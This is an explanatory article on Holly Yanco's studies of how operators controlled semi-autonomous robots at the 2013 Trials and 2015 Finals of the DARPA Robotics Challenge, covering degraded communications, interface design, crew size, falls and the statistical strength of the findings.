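# Holly Yanco's analysis of human-robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge

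## What was the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and why study its operators?

The DARPA Robotics Challenge was a prize competition run from 2012 to 2015 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense. Teams used semi-autonomous robots to do jobs that might arise in an industrial disaster, such as driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve or cutting through a wall. Holly Yanco, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, studied the robots' operators with Adam Norton and other colleagues at the two contests with physical robots, the Trials of December 2013 and the Finals of June 2015. They examined human-robot interaction (HRI), which covers how people command a robot, receive information from it and share work with it.

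### From Fukushima to the Finals

The contest grew out of the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima, Japan. DARPA had worked to send robots there, and Gill Pratt, who managed the challenge, called the disaster "a great inspiration" (Pellerin, 2015, *Human-robot Teams Compete June 5 at DARPA Finals*). Pratt wanted the robots to help in the first day or two of an emergency, not in the clean-up weeks or years later.

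The first contest, in June 2013, took place in simulation. Under DARPA's *VRC Rules*, teams wrote software to control a simulated robot, and the best performers became eligible for one of about six real Atlas humanoids built by Boston Dynamics. According to DARPA (2013), 16 teams then attempted eight tasks at the Trials, held at a Florida speedway, and the top eight became eligible for up to $1 million to prepare for the Finals. Each task was a separate event with a 30-minute limit and was worth up to four points. The Japanese team Schaft won the Trials but later withdrew from the competition.

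For the Finals, in Pomona, California, DARPA took away the safety tethers, power cords and wired network connections that had helped the robots at the Trials, as Robohub's *DARPA announces new challenges, teams and research goals for the DRC's finale* (2014) explained. It also joined the tasks into one course. Within an hour, a robot had to:

1. drive a vehicle 100 metres to the site;
2. get out of the vehicle;
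3. open a door and go through it;
4. turn a valve through a full circle;
5. cut a hole in a sheet of drywall with a power tool;
6. do a surprise task, which was a lever on one day and a plug to move between sockets on the other;
7. cross uneven blocks or get through loose debris;
8. climb a flight of stairs.

According to KAIST (2015), the Korean university whose team won, each task earned one point and time broke ties. Teams had one run on each of two days, and the better run counted. Teams could reset a fallen robot, although Pellerin had reported before the event that robots would have to get up without any help. One Atlas fell on the blocks on the first day, went back to the door after a reset, and still finished with seven points.

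| Place | Team | Robot | Points | Time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | KAIST | DRC-HUBO, a humanoid that can kneel and roll on wheels | 8 | 44:28 |
| 2 | IHMC Robotics | Running Man, an Atlas | 8 | 50:26 |
| 3 | Tartan Rescue | CHIMP, with tracks on its arms and legs | 8 | 55:15 |
| 4 | NimbRo Rescue | Momaro, with four legs that end in wheels | 7 | 34:00 |
| 5 | RoboSimian | RoboSimian, with four limbs and wheels | 7 | 47:59 |
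| 6 | MIT | an Atlas | 7 | 50:25 |
| 7 | WPI-CMU | an Atlas | 7 | 56:06 |

These are the standings in Scientific American's *Korean Robot Takes Home $2M Prize in DARPA Challenge*, and the top four teams' own accounts agree with them. Twenty-three teams took part, which is the number in the Defense Department's *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (2015) and matches the final standings. Scientific American gives 25, the number DARPA expected before the event. KAIST gives 24, as does Spice in the Carnegie Mellon University report *CHIMP Completes All Disaster Response Tasks*. Only three teams completed the course, which Crowe (2015), in *Why So Many Robots Struggled with the DARPA Challenge*, attributed partly to the poor communications link.

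### Why DARPA spoiled the link

DARPA deliberately degraded the link between the robots and their operators. Pratt told reporters that communications are among the first things to fail in a disaster, and that the critical goal was to improve how people and robots work together remotely over a bad connection. On such a link, a robot has to be able to open a door without an instruction every second, and its operator has to follow events from limited data. *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Krotkov, Hackett and colleagues, 2017), the organisers' official account, describes the degraded link as a way to encourage supervised autonomy, in which the robot carries out steps by itself while a person oversees it. DARPA also hoped that better autonomy would let non-experts supervise robots, but the contest did not test this because the teams' own members operated the robots.

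At the Trials, the link between operator and robot switched between good and bad conditions every minute. In good conditions it carried 1 megabit per second, and a signal took 100 milliseconds to make the round trip. In bad conditions it carried 100 kilobits per second, and the round trip took one second.

The Finals had a more elaborate rule. IWL, which supplied the equipment that degraded the network, gives the rule in full in *Degrading the Network at the DARPA Robotics Finals*. A two-way channel of 9,600 bits per second stayed open throughout and carried all the operators' commands. A much faster channel, at 300 megabits per second, carried data only from robot to operator. It stayed open during the outdoor tasks (driving, getting out of the vehicle, the door and the stairs). Indoors it opened for just one second at a time, between blackouts of up to about 30 seconds whose timing the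 teams did not know in advance. The blackouts grew shorter as the run went on and stopped after 45 minutes, by which time KAIST had finished its winning run.

A one-second burst at the Finals could carry 37.5 megabytes, so even with 30-second blackouts an operator could receive around 70 megabytes a minute, compared with an average of about four over the Trials link. But operators at the Finals didn't get a continuous flow of data while the robot was indoors. Their picture of the scene could be detailed but might be half a minute old, long enough for a robot to seriously damage itself.

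Teams put much of their effort into filling that gap. *NimbRo Rescue* (Schwarz, Rodehutskors and colleagues, 2018) describes how the fourth-placed team used its 9,600 bits. Once a second the system sent a camera image of 160 by 120 pixels, the positions of the robot's joints, a few laser points outlining the hand and nearby objects, and the loudness of the sound at the right hand, from which the operators could tell whether the drill was running. It sent full-size images and the 3D map in the next burst. Other teams sent three complete samples a second, hoping one would fit through the window. IWL's staff noticed that the more successful robots tended to use the least data and took this as a sign of greater autonomy. That may be right, but IWL published no figures by team, and better compression would also have reduced data use.

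### Turning a valve from a quarter of a mile away

At the Finals, the operators sat in a garage about a quarter of a mile from the course. Their only information about the valve came from the robot's sensors.

One way to turn it is **teleoperation**, in which a person at a distance directs the robot's movements. The operator guides the robot's hand to the rim, closes the fingers and steers the hand around, correcting as the images come in. NimbRo Rescue built an immersive version. Its operator wore a head-mounted display and held a magnetic tracker in each hand, and the robot's hands followed the trackers. Teleoperation lets a person judge every movement, but it works much less well when the images are late.

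In **shared autonomy**, the robot does some parts of the task itself and a person decides or does the rest. *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017), the final report from the runner-up, the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, describes an interface with a menu of virtual objects such as doors, ladders and valves. The operator laid a virtual door over the real one in the camera image and clicked on it, and the robot then used points attached to the model to find its way through. For a valve, the operator could attach a virtual hand to the virtual wheel so that the two turned together. The person recognises the object and shows where it is, which people do well, and the software works out the movements. This division of work means that much less data has to cross the communications link.

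Either way the operator needs **situation awareness**, a grasp of the state of the robot, its surroundings and the task. The operator has to know, for example, whether the fingers are behind the rim or in front of it, whether the grip has slipped, and whether the robot's legs can hold its posture. IHMC's robot fell at the Trials when its right knee gave way. The team knew that this knee was unreliable and that squatting to reach the valve pushed both knees to their limits, but forgot to make the robot stand up before it walked. Better sensors might not have helped, since the team already had the information it needed.

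**Sensor fusion** here means showing several kinds of robot data in one display, so that the operator doesn't have to match separate pictures mentally during a timed task. A camera shows what a valve looks like but is a poor guide to depth. A laser scanner measures depth, but IHMC's was unreliable at edges. When the beam struck both the valve's rim and the wall behind it, the scanner returned a distance somewhere in between. This left a trail of false points between the rim and the wall, where the robot's fingers had to go. IHMC's engineers coloured the laser points by distance so that the operator could estimate the rim's real thickness. In another mode, the points took their colours from the camera image, which made small features easier to pick out.

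### A natural experiment in interfaces

DARPA (2014) announced the Finals as a competition of "human-robot systems" and listed control interfaces among the things the teams were designing. Pratt estimated that half or more of the software's intelligence went into the human interface rather than the robot. Each team built its own interface, and all of them faced the same tasks over the same bad communications link. Over two days, researchers could observe some twenty independent solutions to one design problem, more than any laboratory could easily commission.

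The clearest example is the seven teams, out of 23 finalists, that used the same model of robot, Atlas. They scored 8, 7, 7, 5, 3, 2 and 0. The robot's body cannot explain that spread. The interfaces may explain part of it, but the teams also differed in control software, practice time and luck with hardware.

Competitors came to think that the operators mattered a great deal. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected reports from the teams and found that operators on all of the top six had made major errors, each leading to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Their own team, WPI-CMU, entered the contest thinking that robots were the problem and left convinced that human-robot interaction was the most cost-effective area in which to improve robot performance. However, the teams were reporting voluntarily on themselves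 and may not have known what their operators missed, while outside observers could watch every team in the same way.

DARPA ran the contest and also funded the analysis by Yanco's group. Yanco is first author of the paper on the Trials and last author of the paper on the Finals, *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017). Jean Scholtz, who co-wrote the Finals paper, had worked with Yanco on robot competitions more than a decade earlier.

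### What Yanco had learned from rescue robots

Those earlier competitions were for search-and-rescue robots, which searched for dummy victims in mock-ups of damaged buildings. Drury, Scholtz and Yanco write in *Applying CSCW and HCI Techniques to Human-Robot Interaction* that they chose such events because researchers rarely get to study robots in real disasters. They borrowed their methods from research on how people use computers, alone and in groups. At first they tried to account for every second of a run, but this yielded less insight than they had hoped. They then concentrated on critical incidents, which they defined as cases of actual or potential harm to the robot, a victim or the surroundings. At the DARPA contests, comparable events would include falls, slips, missed grasps and resets.

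Competitions also had drawbacks. The researchers had to watch in silence and could not ask operators to think aloud, as they would in an ordinary usability test, so they relied on short interviews after each run. The operators were the robots' developers, not rescue workers. Drury and colleagues therefore treated the performance they saw as an upper bound, reasoning that if the person who built an interface had trouble with it, others probably would too. Yanco's rescue research also compared developers with a fire chief at the controls, who was much closer to the intended user.

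The most detailed of these analyses concerns the 2003 RoboCup rescue competition in Padua, Italy. For *Evaluation of Human-Robot Interaction Awareness in Search and Rescue*, Scholtz, Young and colleagues (2004) had two people code videos of 12 runs by the top three teams for incidents with bad outcomes. The coders found 52 incidents, about half of which involved a robot that was stuck on an obstacle or held up by one. They agreed closely on how to classify the incidents they both spotted, but they both spotted only 71% of the total. One team's operator steered through extremely tight spaces by tilting a camera down to see the robot's front wheels against nearby obstacles.

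Scholtz and colleagues traced every incident to the operator not knowing enough about the robot's location, condition or surroundings. This was one of five kinds of awareness in their scheme, which also included what people know about each other's activities and what a robot knows of its operator's commands. The finding is a little less striking than it sounds, because the other four kinds had little chance to fail when each team had one operator, a simple mission and robots that did nothing by themselves.

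The group drew preliminary guidelines for interface design from the rescue studies. An interface should show a map of where the robot has been and give more information about the space immediately around it. It should combine sensor data so that operators don't have to do it in their heads, and use as few windows as possible. It should also help the operator choose how much autonomy to use, though this advice had little application in 2003, when few of the robots the group had studied had much autonomy. At the DARPA contests, many robots could do parts of a task themselves, and several people often shared the work of operating one robot.

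## What did the first study, at the 2013 Trials, measure and find?

In *Analysis of Human‐robot Interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Trials*, Yanco, Norton and colleagues (2015) compared how eight teams operated their robots with how well those teams performed. They counted 15 competing teams at the Trials, one fewer than DARPA did. To keep the teams anonymous, they labelled the eight A to H in order of score, so Team A scored highest of the eight but did not necessarily win the Trials.

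### Watching both ends of the link

The researchers observed in pairs, with one person on the field near the robot and another in the control room with the operators. They covered 43 task attempts out of a possible 64, as each of the eight teams could attempt eight tasks.

Notes from the control room showed that Team F's robot fell after an operator forgot to press a button. An observer on the field would have seen only the fall, and might reasonably have blamed the robot's balance or the ground. An interface could address the actual cause by warning about the missing step or carrying it out automatically, whereas better balance control would not help an operator remember it.

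DARPA awarded points based on its own subtasks, but the researchers divided the tasks differently. Their categories were walking on clear ground, walking past or over obstacles, simple manipulation (such as turning a valve by hand) and tool use (such as cutting a wall with a drill). An official score of two points out of four shows that a team got partway through a task. The researchers' subtasks show whether the team's robot had trouble walking or using its hands, and they let the researchers compare similar actions across tasks.

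The observers also recorded critical incidents and what the operators said. People who share a robot have to talk to each other, even without being asked to think aloud. The researchers coded 1,397 utterances, about 32 per observed attempt, and separated talk about communications from talk about the task.

The operators' talk is useful evidence of where a team's attention went, but it needs careful interpretation. A person working alone has little reason to speak, so the amount of talk depends partly on the size of the crew. The content can also be ambiguous. Operators might discuss the communications link because it is delaying them, or because their interface shows its condition clearly and they are planning around it.

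Coders can also disagree about what a remark concerns. Kappa, the usual measure of their agreement, corrects for matches that would occur by chance. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) gives the formula as the difference between observed and chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. If two coders agree on 80% of remarks and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

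The Trials study's agreement scores were 1.0, 0.84, 0.67, 0.63 and 0.55. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a medical study, describes two common scales for interpreting such scores. On the more generous scale, by Landis and Koch, 0.55 is moderate, 0.63 and 0.67 are substantial, and 0.84 is almost perfect. McHugh's stricter scale rates 0.55 as weak, 0.63 and 0.67 as moderate, and 0.84 as strong. Kappa can also fall when nearly all the data belong to one category, even if the coders usually agree, so a low score doesn't always mean the coding was careless. Still, the weaker scores are a reason to trust large differences between teams more than small ones.

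### From joint angles to waypoints

The teams' control methods ranged from typing in joint angles to setting waypoints. An operator typing in joint angles has to know or work out which combination of shoulder, elbow and wrist angles will bring the hand to the valve. With waypoints, the operator marks a destination and the robot works out how to move its joints to get there.

Other interfaces fell between these extremes. *Robots Compete in Disaster Scenarios*, in Communications of the ACM, describes MIT's interface, which worked much like IHMC's virtual objects, except that the operator pointed out the object and the software then fitted the template. Seth Teller, one of the team's leaders, explained that a valve can move in only one way, so once an object is identified as a valve, the robot needs only a simple motion plan to carry out a command to turn it clockwise.

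Yanco and colleagues also used three levels to rate interaction amount, meaning how much operator input a control method needs to produce a given robot action. They illustrated the levels with a robot that has to take five steps forward. An operator who commands each step separately provides much more input than one who commands all five at once.

Teller gave a similar example from MIT's development. At the Trials, picking up a drill took separate commands to locate the drill, walk to the table and grab it. A few months later, one command did all three.

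A low amount of interaction does not necessarily mean that a robot is capable. If a robot replays a recorded arm movement when its operator presses a button, the operator does very little, but the robot perceives and decides nothing, and it will miss if the valve is a few centimetres from its expected position. This distinction matters because the researchers called the measure "interface automation" in a manuscript of the paper and the amount of interaction in the published abstract, but still stated their conclusion in that abstract in terms of automation. They could directly observe only the operators' input.

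Operators gave some of that input to check the robot's planned actions. Murphy, Iagnemma and Overholt (2015), in *Meta‐analysis of Autonomy at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Trials*, surveyed the teams separately and found that they generally used supervision and simulation to approve actions in small pieces rather than to rehearse a whole sequence. This is a cautious way to run an expensive robot, but it's slow when each approval requires a new image. In the bad minutes at the Trials, a 100-kilobyte image would have taken about eight seconds to arrive, compared with less than one second in the good minutes.

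### What went with a high score

The observers recorded 77 critical incidents, or almost two per attempt. Of these, 33 were falls or resets, although one of the paper's tables lists 12 falls and 21 resets and another lists 10 and 23. The discrepancy is too small to affect the overall findings, but comparisons between teams should not rest on one or two incidents.

Team A fits the researchers' account best. It had a single active operator, meaning someone who controls the robot through an input device, unlike passive operators, who watch, advise or monitor. Its interface had a high level of sensor fusion. The team succeeded in 94% of its mobility subtasks and 100% of its manipulation subtasks.

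Team E fits the pattern less well. It averaged 7.2 operators, an outlier, yet came fifth of the eight teams. It also matched the two best teams, A and B, on one measure of efficiency, spending 75% of its time on subtasks. Its large crew therefore does not seem to have left its robot idle for longer than theirs.

Yanco and colleagues found no relationship between speed and situation awareness. This is a little surprising, because operators who understand the scene should need less time to puzzle over it. But they may also notice more hazards and slow down, and operators who misread the scene can work quickly until the robot falls. With so few teams, the study could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

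### Did fewer operators lead to better performance?

According to the published abstract, the study found that "more sensor fusion, fewer operators, and more automation lead to better performance", confirming guidelines that researchers had already drawn up for ground robots. The claim about operators is the easiest of the three to test, because the paper lists how many operators each team had.

Spearman's rank correlation is a suitable test. It compares the teams' order by score, from best to worst, with their order by number of operators, from fewest to most. With eight teams and no ties, the formula is 1 − (sum of d²) / 84, where d is the difference between a team's two ranks. Identical orders give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. The test uses only ranks, so the size of the gap between Team E's 7.2 operators and the next largest crew doesn't affect the result.

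The correlations below are a new calculation from the paper's operator counts, not results reported by Yanco and colleagues.

| Operators counted | Correlation with rank | Needed for 5% significance (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| Active only | about 0.70 | about 0.74 |
| Active and passive | about 0.44 | about 0.74 |

Neither figure reaches the threshold given in *Critical values for Spearman's rank correlation coefficient*, a standard statistical table. Based on rough estimates from a second table, *Probabilities of the Spearman Correlation*, chance would produce a relationship at least this strong between 6% and 10% of the time for active operators and more than 20% of the time for all operators.

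The researchers already expected smaller crews to do better, so one could reasonably use a one-sided test, which counts only chance results in that direction. This halves the probabilities and brings the figure for active operators just under 5%. However, the study examined several features of the teams, and each additional feature raises the chance that at least one will correlate with the ranking by luck. Testing five unrelated features, each at the 5% level, would produce at least one false positive about 23% of the time.

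The data offer some support for having fewer people at the controls, but much less for having fewer people in the room. A team could give one person the controls and still keep colleagues nearby to watch the robot's temperature or spot a loose grip.

Even a stronger correlation would not explain why the smaller crews did better. Several operators need time to agree on what to do and avoid working at cross purposes. But the robot's performance could also have affected the crew's size. A reliable robot may need only one operator, while a team whose robot keeps failing calls in the specialists who built its arm, legs and vision software.

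### The robots were different too

Seven teams at the Trials used Atlas and nine built their own robots, according to Communications of the ACM. The winner, Schaft, had worked with its robot for 20 months, according to Teller, while MIT had had its Atlas for four. MIT does not allow munitions on campus, and US export rules classified Atlas as one, so the team could not accept the robot until officials reclassified it. Schaft's robot also had water-cooled motors that could exert a lot of force without overheating.

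Small features of a robot's body could decide a task. Atkeson and colleagues note that robots able to walk with their knees pointing backwards did very well on the ladder, while the Atlas robots, which could not, had a lot of trouble. Conditions also varied. Teller recalled that the door task took place on a gusty day, with the door swinging back and forth. These factors had little to do with the interfaces, but they affected the scores that the researchers compared the interfaces against. Because the teams are anonymous, readers can't easily account for these effects.

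Ranks also don't show how far apart the teams were. DARPA published the scores of the eight teams that qualified for further funding, which are not necessarily the eight in the study. Schaft scored 27 points out of 32, the runner-up scored 20, and two teams tied on 11. A feature that seems to explain why one team ranked just above another may therefore be explaining a difference of seven points or no difference in score.

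Schaft's result also fits poorly with the claim about automation. Teller, who led a rival team, credited Schaft's success partly to "a very skilled puppeteering operator" who controlled the robot's precise movements in real time, helped by a camera in the palm of the robot's free hand. If this outsider's description is right, the highest-scoring team at the Trials relied on close human control, with a good robot and a good view of the work. Teller expected this approach to lose its advantage if DARPA cut communications altogether for parts of the next contest. The value of automation would then depend on the communications link, which is a narrower claim than the one in the abstract.

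The three recommended features are also hard to separate. Team A had both a single active operator and high sensor fusion, and eight teams are too few to show how much each contributed. Yanco and colleagues already knew the results when they looked for reasons why some teams ranked higher. In a sample this small, researchers can usually find something the leaders have in common and a special reason for any team that breaks the pattern, as Team E does here.

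DARPA's later Subterranean Challenge, in which teams of robots explored underground spaces, allowed each team only one human supervisor. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) reports that a team could win this way but that the supervisor was overloaded. Each time the supervisor switched to another robot, they had to request its map or sensor data, wait for it to arrive and choose a new goal. Meanwhile, they had to check a second interface for the mission's status and reports of objects the robots had found. Unlike the operators at the Trials, the supervisor managed several robots, but the difficulty is relevant to any small crew. Removing people reduces coordination only if the interface or the robot can take over their work.

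## How did the Finals teams divide the work, and what went with success and failure?

The Finals study had a much larger sample than the Trials study, which covered eight teams. Twenty of the 23 Finals teams let observers into their control rooms, and Norton and colleagues watched all 23 robots on the field. They described each participating team's robot, operator strategy, control methods and sensor fusion. They broke the tasks into subtasks and classified these by the complexity of the movement or handling. They then correlated the teams' characteristics with task attempts, times and critical incidents.

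Better performance was associated with a combination of features, including balancing the operator's capabilities with the robot's and having several fused displays with variable reference frames (the viewpoints or coordinate systems in which data appear). This account is based on the study's public abstract, which gives no figures for individual teams.

A second viewpoint can show an operator what the robot's own view hides. NimbRo Rescue's operator wore a headset that normally showed the scene from the robot's position, which suits reaching but can hide whatever is behind the hand. Schwarz and colleagues report that the operator could also slide the viewpoint across the floor with a thumb stick, or press a button to look back from the opposite direction. The Atlas robot used by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) could not turn its head sideways. For the Trials,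 the team merged pictures from the head and chest cameras into one wide view, so the operator could look to the right while the robot faced ahead.

The finding about balance is harder to interpret. In So Kweon of KAIST, which finished first, described to MIT Technology Review "a nice balance" between human operation and the robot's understanding of its surroundings. Tony Stentz of Tartan Rescue, which finished third, similarly said that the person and the robot each did what they were good at. Lower-placed teams also designed for balance. If nearly every team aimed for it, balance explains little about their results unless researchers can measure it without knowing the scores.

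Norton and colleagues write that these features "positively impacted" performance, but, as with the Trials, correlations alone cannot establish that. The study did cover a wide range of results. According to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*, 19 teams scored points and ten scored more than half of those available.

### Who did what

The teams' own papers, and those of their rivals, give a more concrete picture. They are separate evidence, not findings of the study.

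| Team and task | Who found the object | Who planned the movement | Who approved it | Who carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHMC | The operator, with a virtual model | Software, guided by the operator or a script | The operator | The robot |
| MIT | Software, after the operator marked the area | Software, within a prepared sequence | The operator, when prompted | The robot, or the operator by teleoperation after a failure |
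| RoboSimian | Wrist sensors detected contact | The team, in practice sessions | No one during a behaviour, which ran by itself | The robot |
| TROOPER | Software | Software, from a goal set by the operator | The operator could step in at any stage | The robot, asking for guidance when necessary |
| NimbRo, valve | A support operator | The team, as adjustable stored motions | A support operator, using the hand camera | The robot, one motion at a time |
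| NimbRo, lever | The upper-body operator | The same operator, by moving a hand | The same operator | The robot's arm, following the hand |

IHMC kept its operator closely involved. According to Romay, Kohlbrecher and colleagues (2016) in *Collaborative Autonomy Between High-level Behaviors and Human Operators for Remote Manipulation Tasks*, the operator could choose a grasp, a place to stand or a path of footsteps relative to a virtual object. For longer jobs, the operator ran a script, a fixed sequence of actions, and intervened if necessary. Romay's own team, ViGIR, used software that could branch to different actions depending on what happened. Romay and colleagues describe this as more expressive than IHMC's scripts but acknowledge that IHMC's approach was highly effective. ViGIR finished outside the top seven, so more flexible automation did not guarantee a high placing.

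RoboSimian's team did much of the work before the contest. *Team RoboSimian* (Karumanchi, Edelberg and colleagues, 2016) describes how the team stored movements that had worked in practice and reused them on the day. They recorded each movement relative to the object or task, not the room, so if a valve stood half a metre further left than in practice, the movement could shift with it. Force sensors in the wrists triggered each step on contact, which let the robot tolerate small errors in position.

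TROOPER, another Atlas team, gave its software more responsibility. The operator set a high-level goal, and the software assembled a chain of subtasks to reach it. If a subtask failed or conditions changed, the software built a new chain. It could also determine when to ask a person for guidance. This spares the operator a lot of routine supervision, but it works only if the software can detect when it needs help. MIT's engineers doubted that their software could always do this, so they scheduled the human checks in advance.

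NimbRo Rescue relied much more on people. One main operator controlled the robot's lower body and another controlled its upper body, while seven others supported them. Two of the seven cleaned up the 3D map and highlighted parts of it, one arranged the view in the headset, and another watched the motors' temperatures.

The operators handed control to one another several times to cut the wall. The upper-body operator grasped the drill, and a support operator turned the robot's hand over, closed it fully and switched the drill on. The upper-body operator then positioned the drill, the lower-body operator drove the robot towards the wall, and the robot made the cut using a stored motion. Because the robot was out of line, the cut left some of the material in place, so a support operator manually moved the arm up and broke the drywall.

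A crew of that size is expensive, but it had an advantage in training. NimbRo began regular tests of entire runs only about two weeks before the Finals. Schwarz and colleagues believe that such a short training period was possible only because each operator could practise with a separate interface and improve it independently. They also trained substitutes for the main jobs in case of illness. For future use, they wanted more automation so that fewer people could run the robot.

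Despite these differences, Atkeson and colleagues were surprised by how much the teams had in common, especially the top Atlas teams. Operators pointed out objects and corrected mistakes, while software planned the walking and kept the robot balanced. No robot was fully teleoperated or fully autonomous, even for a single task. None could take an instruction such as "turn valve 204" and work out which valve that was and how to turn it. Pratt told MIT Technology Review that the robots were "mostly just puppets".

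### The valve in two clicks

MIT's system is the best documented. Marion, Fallon and colleagues, in *Director*, describe an interface of that name which the team built between the Trials and the Finals. Its main screen had a tab for each task, with the steps listed in order. For the valve, the work went roughly as follows:

1. The operator clicked on two points around the valve in a camera image.
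2. Software searched that part of the laser scan and placed a virtual valve over the real one.
3. The operator checked the fit and adjusted it if necessary.
4. Software calculated where the robot should stand, depending on which hand it would use, and planned the footsteps.
5. The operator approved the plan and the robot walked to the valve.
6. Software planned the reach, the grasp and the turn from information attached to the virtual valve, and the operator approved the movements before the robot made them.

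The team preferred clicking on a flat image because it required less precision than clicking in the 3D scan. The laser took six seconds to scan the scene at the resolution MIT wanted, and Marion and colleagues thought a faster sensor would have sped up the operation considerably.

When approving a movement, MIT's operator had to check whether an arm was about to hit something. The team's planner could avoid obstacles automatically, but this took between 10 and 60 seconds and sometimes produced awkward motions, so the team turned off the collision checks.

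The valve sequence ran without interruption on both days. The robot used its left hand on the first day because a fall had damaged its right arm. It used its right hand on the second day, and the two times differed by only seven seconds. Each run used nine automatically generated plans and no teleoperation.

Excluding driving, the published counts for MIT's two runs total 79 automatic plans and 29 teleoperated ones. The operators used teleoperation only for the door on the day the arm was damaged, the surprise lever, and the drill. MIT's automation worked well on tasks the team had prepared for in detail, but each new task took a lot of programming. Operators interrupted the automatic sequences four times, each time because a person had noticed a problem that the software had not detected.

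This affects how much skill the operator needs, because an interface can make routine work easy for a beginner but still require an expert when something goes wrong. Marion and colleagues designed the task screen so that anyone on the team could use it, and normal operation took little more than a few clicks and approvals. But when a step failed, someone had to know the sequence well enough to steer the robot around the problem and return control to the software at the right point.

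MIT also ran a laboratory test that separates the effect of the interface from that of the robot better than the contest could. The same operator turned a valve ten times in each of four modes, in random order. The first mode was teleoperation. The next three added, in turn, planning based on a virtual valve, automatic fitting of that valve, and the full task sequence. More automation shortened the task and made its duration more predictable. The result supports automating a well-understood job, but it comes from one operator and one valve that the software could already handle.

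### Speed, safety and falling over

The WPI-CMU team surveyed its competitors partly to settle an argument with Tartan Rescue, the other Carnegie Mellon team. Tartan's tracked robot, CHIMP, was supposed to be stable enough not to fall, but it fell, while WPI-CMU's two-legged Atlas did not. One explanation was that CHIMP's operators had prioritized speed. Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that any robot fell because it was moving too fast, but the reports did show that hurrying led operators to make mistakes.

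According to IEEE Spectrum's *DRC Finals CMU CHIMP Gets Up After Fall*, CHIMP got up by itself after falling on the first day, whereas people had to hoist the other fallen robots upright with a gantry.

WPI-CMU chose to run its Atlas slowly, with one 40-centimetre step every four seconds, a quarter of the walking speed the team had achieved reliably. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues report in *No Falls, No Resets* that it was the only team to attempt all the tasks without a fall or a reset on either day, and that it scored 14 of the 16 points available over the two runs. The team's caution made it the slowest of the four that finished on seven points, and the scoring gave it no credit for performing well twice. That consistency would matter much more at a real disaster, where nobody can go in to pick up the robot.

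The team's safety software tracked the robot's **capture point**, roughly the spot on the ground where it would have to place a foot to come to rest. WPI-CMU corrected this for outside forces, such as a wall pushing back against the drill. In one direction, the formula is

corrected capture point = c + v√(z/g) + Δ

where c is the horizontal position of the robot's centre of mass, v its speed, z its height, g the acceleration due to gravity, and Δ the correction for outside forces and errors in the robot's model. If the centre of mass is one metre up and drifts at 10 centimetres a second, the point moves about 3 centimetres ahead of it. A warning based on the centre of mass alone would ignore that speed and often come too late.

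During arm movements, if the point left a safe zone between and under the feet, the software froze the robot's pose but kept it balancing. On the second day, the right forearm failed just as the robot began to cut the wall. The drill jammed and pushed the robot backwards, the software froze it, and the operator guided it back to a stable posture. WPI-CMU did not score on the task but could continue the run. On the first day, the operators themselves noticed that a foot had landed across two blocks, stopped the robot and worked out how to recover.

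IHMC used a similar measure to warn its operator by sound. Beeping began when the capture point was about 2 centimetres off and sped up as the error grew. At 4 centimetres, the software stopped the arms. IHMC told the WPI-CMU team that this greatly reduced the demands on the operator, who had less need to preview every movement for possible collisions. IHMC also found that its robot walked faster and fell less often once a fall was no longer a disaster, because the operators' attitudes changed.

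### Was it the operator's fault?

WPI-CMU based its view that reducing operator errors was the cheapest way to improve the robots mainly on the mistakes of the top six teams. Because these were the most successful teams, their errors alone cannot explain why other teams did worse. The survey did not compare error rates between high- and low-scoring teams or measure what each kind of improvement would cost. WPI-CMU missed two points because of a program design error and the broken forearm.

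Unreliable hardware affected the teams' results, but how much depended on the methods they chose. WPI-CMU's Atlas ran for hours, or at most days, between failures, and all three of the top Atlas teams had to replace forearms during the Finals. MIT and WPI-CMU used two-handed methods for the drill task, so they needed both forearms to work, and neither team completed the task on either day. IHMC used one hand and succeeded on both days.

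Perception and software faults also caused falls. The AIST-NEDO team's robot fell as it came off the rough terrain because its estimate of the ground's height was off by 4 centimetres. MIT's robot fell on the second day after its software treated a 180-degree turn as minus 180 degrees. Communications sometimes failed when they should have worked, and CHIMP lost its link while driving and crashed the car. Atkeson and colleagues point out that it could have stopped automatically.

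Many failures also had more than one cause. On the first day, MIT's robot fell as it got out of the vehicle because the task sequence did not include a step to turn off the controller that had been working the accelerator. The ankle ended up in the wrong position, and the operators noticed but could not correct it in time. Marion and colleagues call this a bug. The WPI-CMU account says that MIT suffered from operator errors that day, apparently referring to the same fall. Both descriptions are reasonable, so a count of failures by cause could list the fall under either one. MIT's team had also never practised driving and getting out in succession, because its laboratory didn't have enough space.

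NimbRo's failure to climb the stairs also had causes in more than one of these categories. After its first run it had 26 minutes left, plenty of time to climb them by teleoperation. But the robot's motors overheated if it held a strenuous pose for long, so any hesitation by the operators could have made it fall. Stronger motors would have helped, as would software that climbed without waiting for instructions. On the second day, an operator triggered the wrong motion as the robot was getting out of the vehicle, which led to a reset. Later the robot became tangled in debris and overheated during the long effort to free it. Schwarz and colleagues blamed inadequate situation awareness for the entanglement and said the crew had not trained for it.

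The best argument for addressing operator errors first is that they were easier to fix than hardware faults. MIT added the missing step before its second run, and the robot got out of the vehicle without trouble. NimbRo's crew thought that a better interface could have prevented the wrong command, whereas fixing the robot's overheating would have required cooled or more powerful motors. The Atlas teams depended on Boston Dynamics for repairs. Atkeson and colleagues note that operators still made mistakes after months of extensive practice, so they also wanted interfaces that could block or undo errors.

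## What did the researchers recommend, and has later work borne it out?

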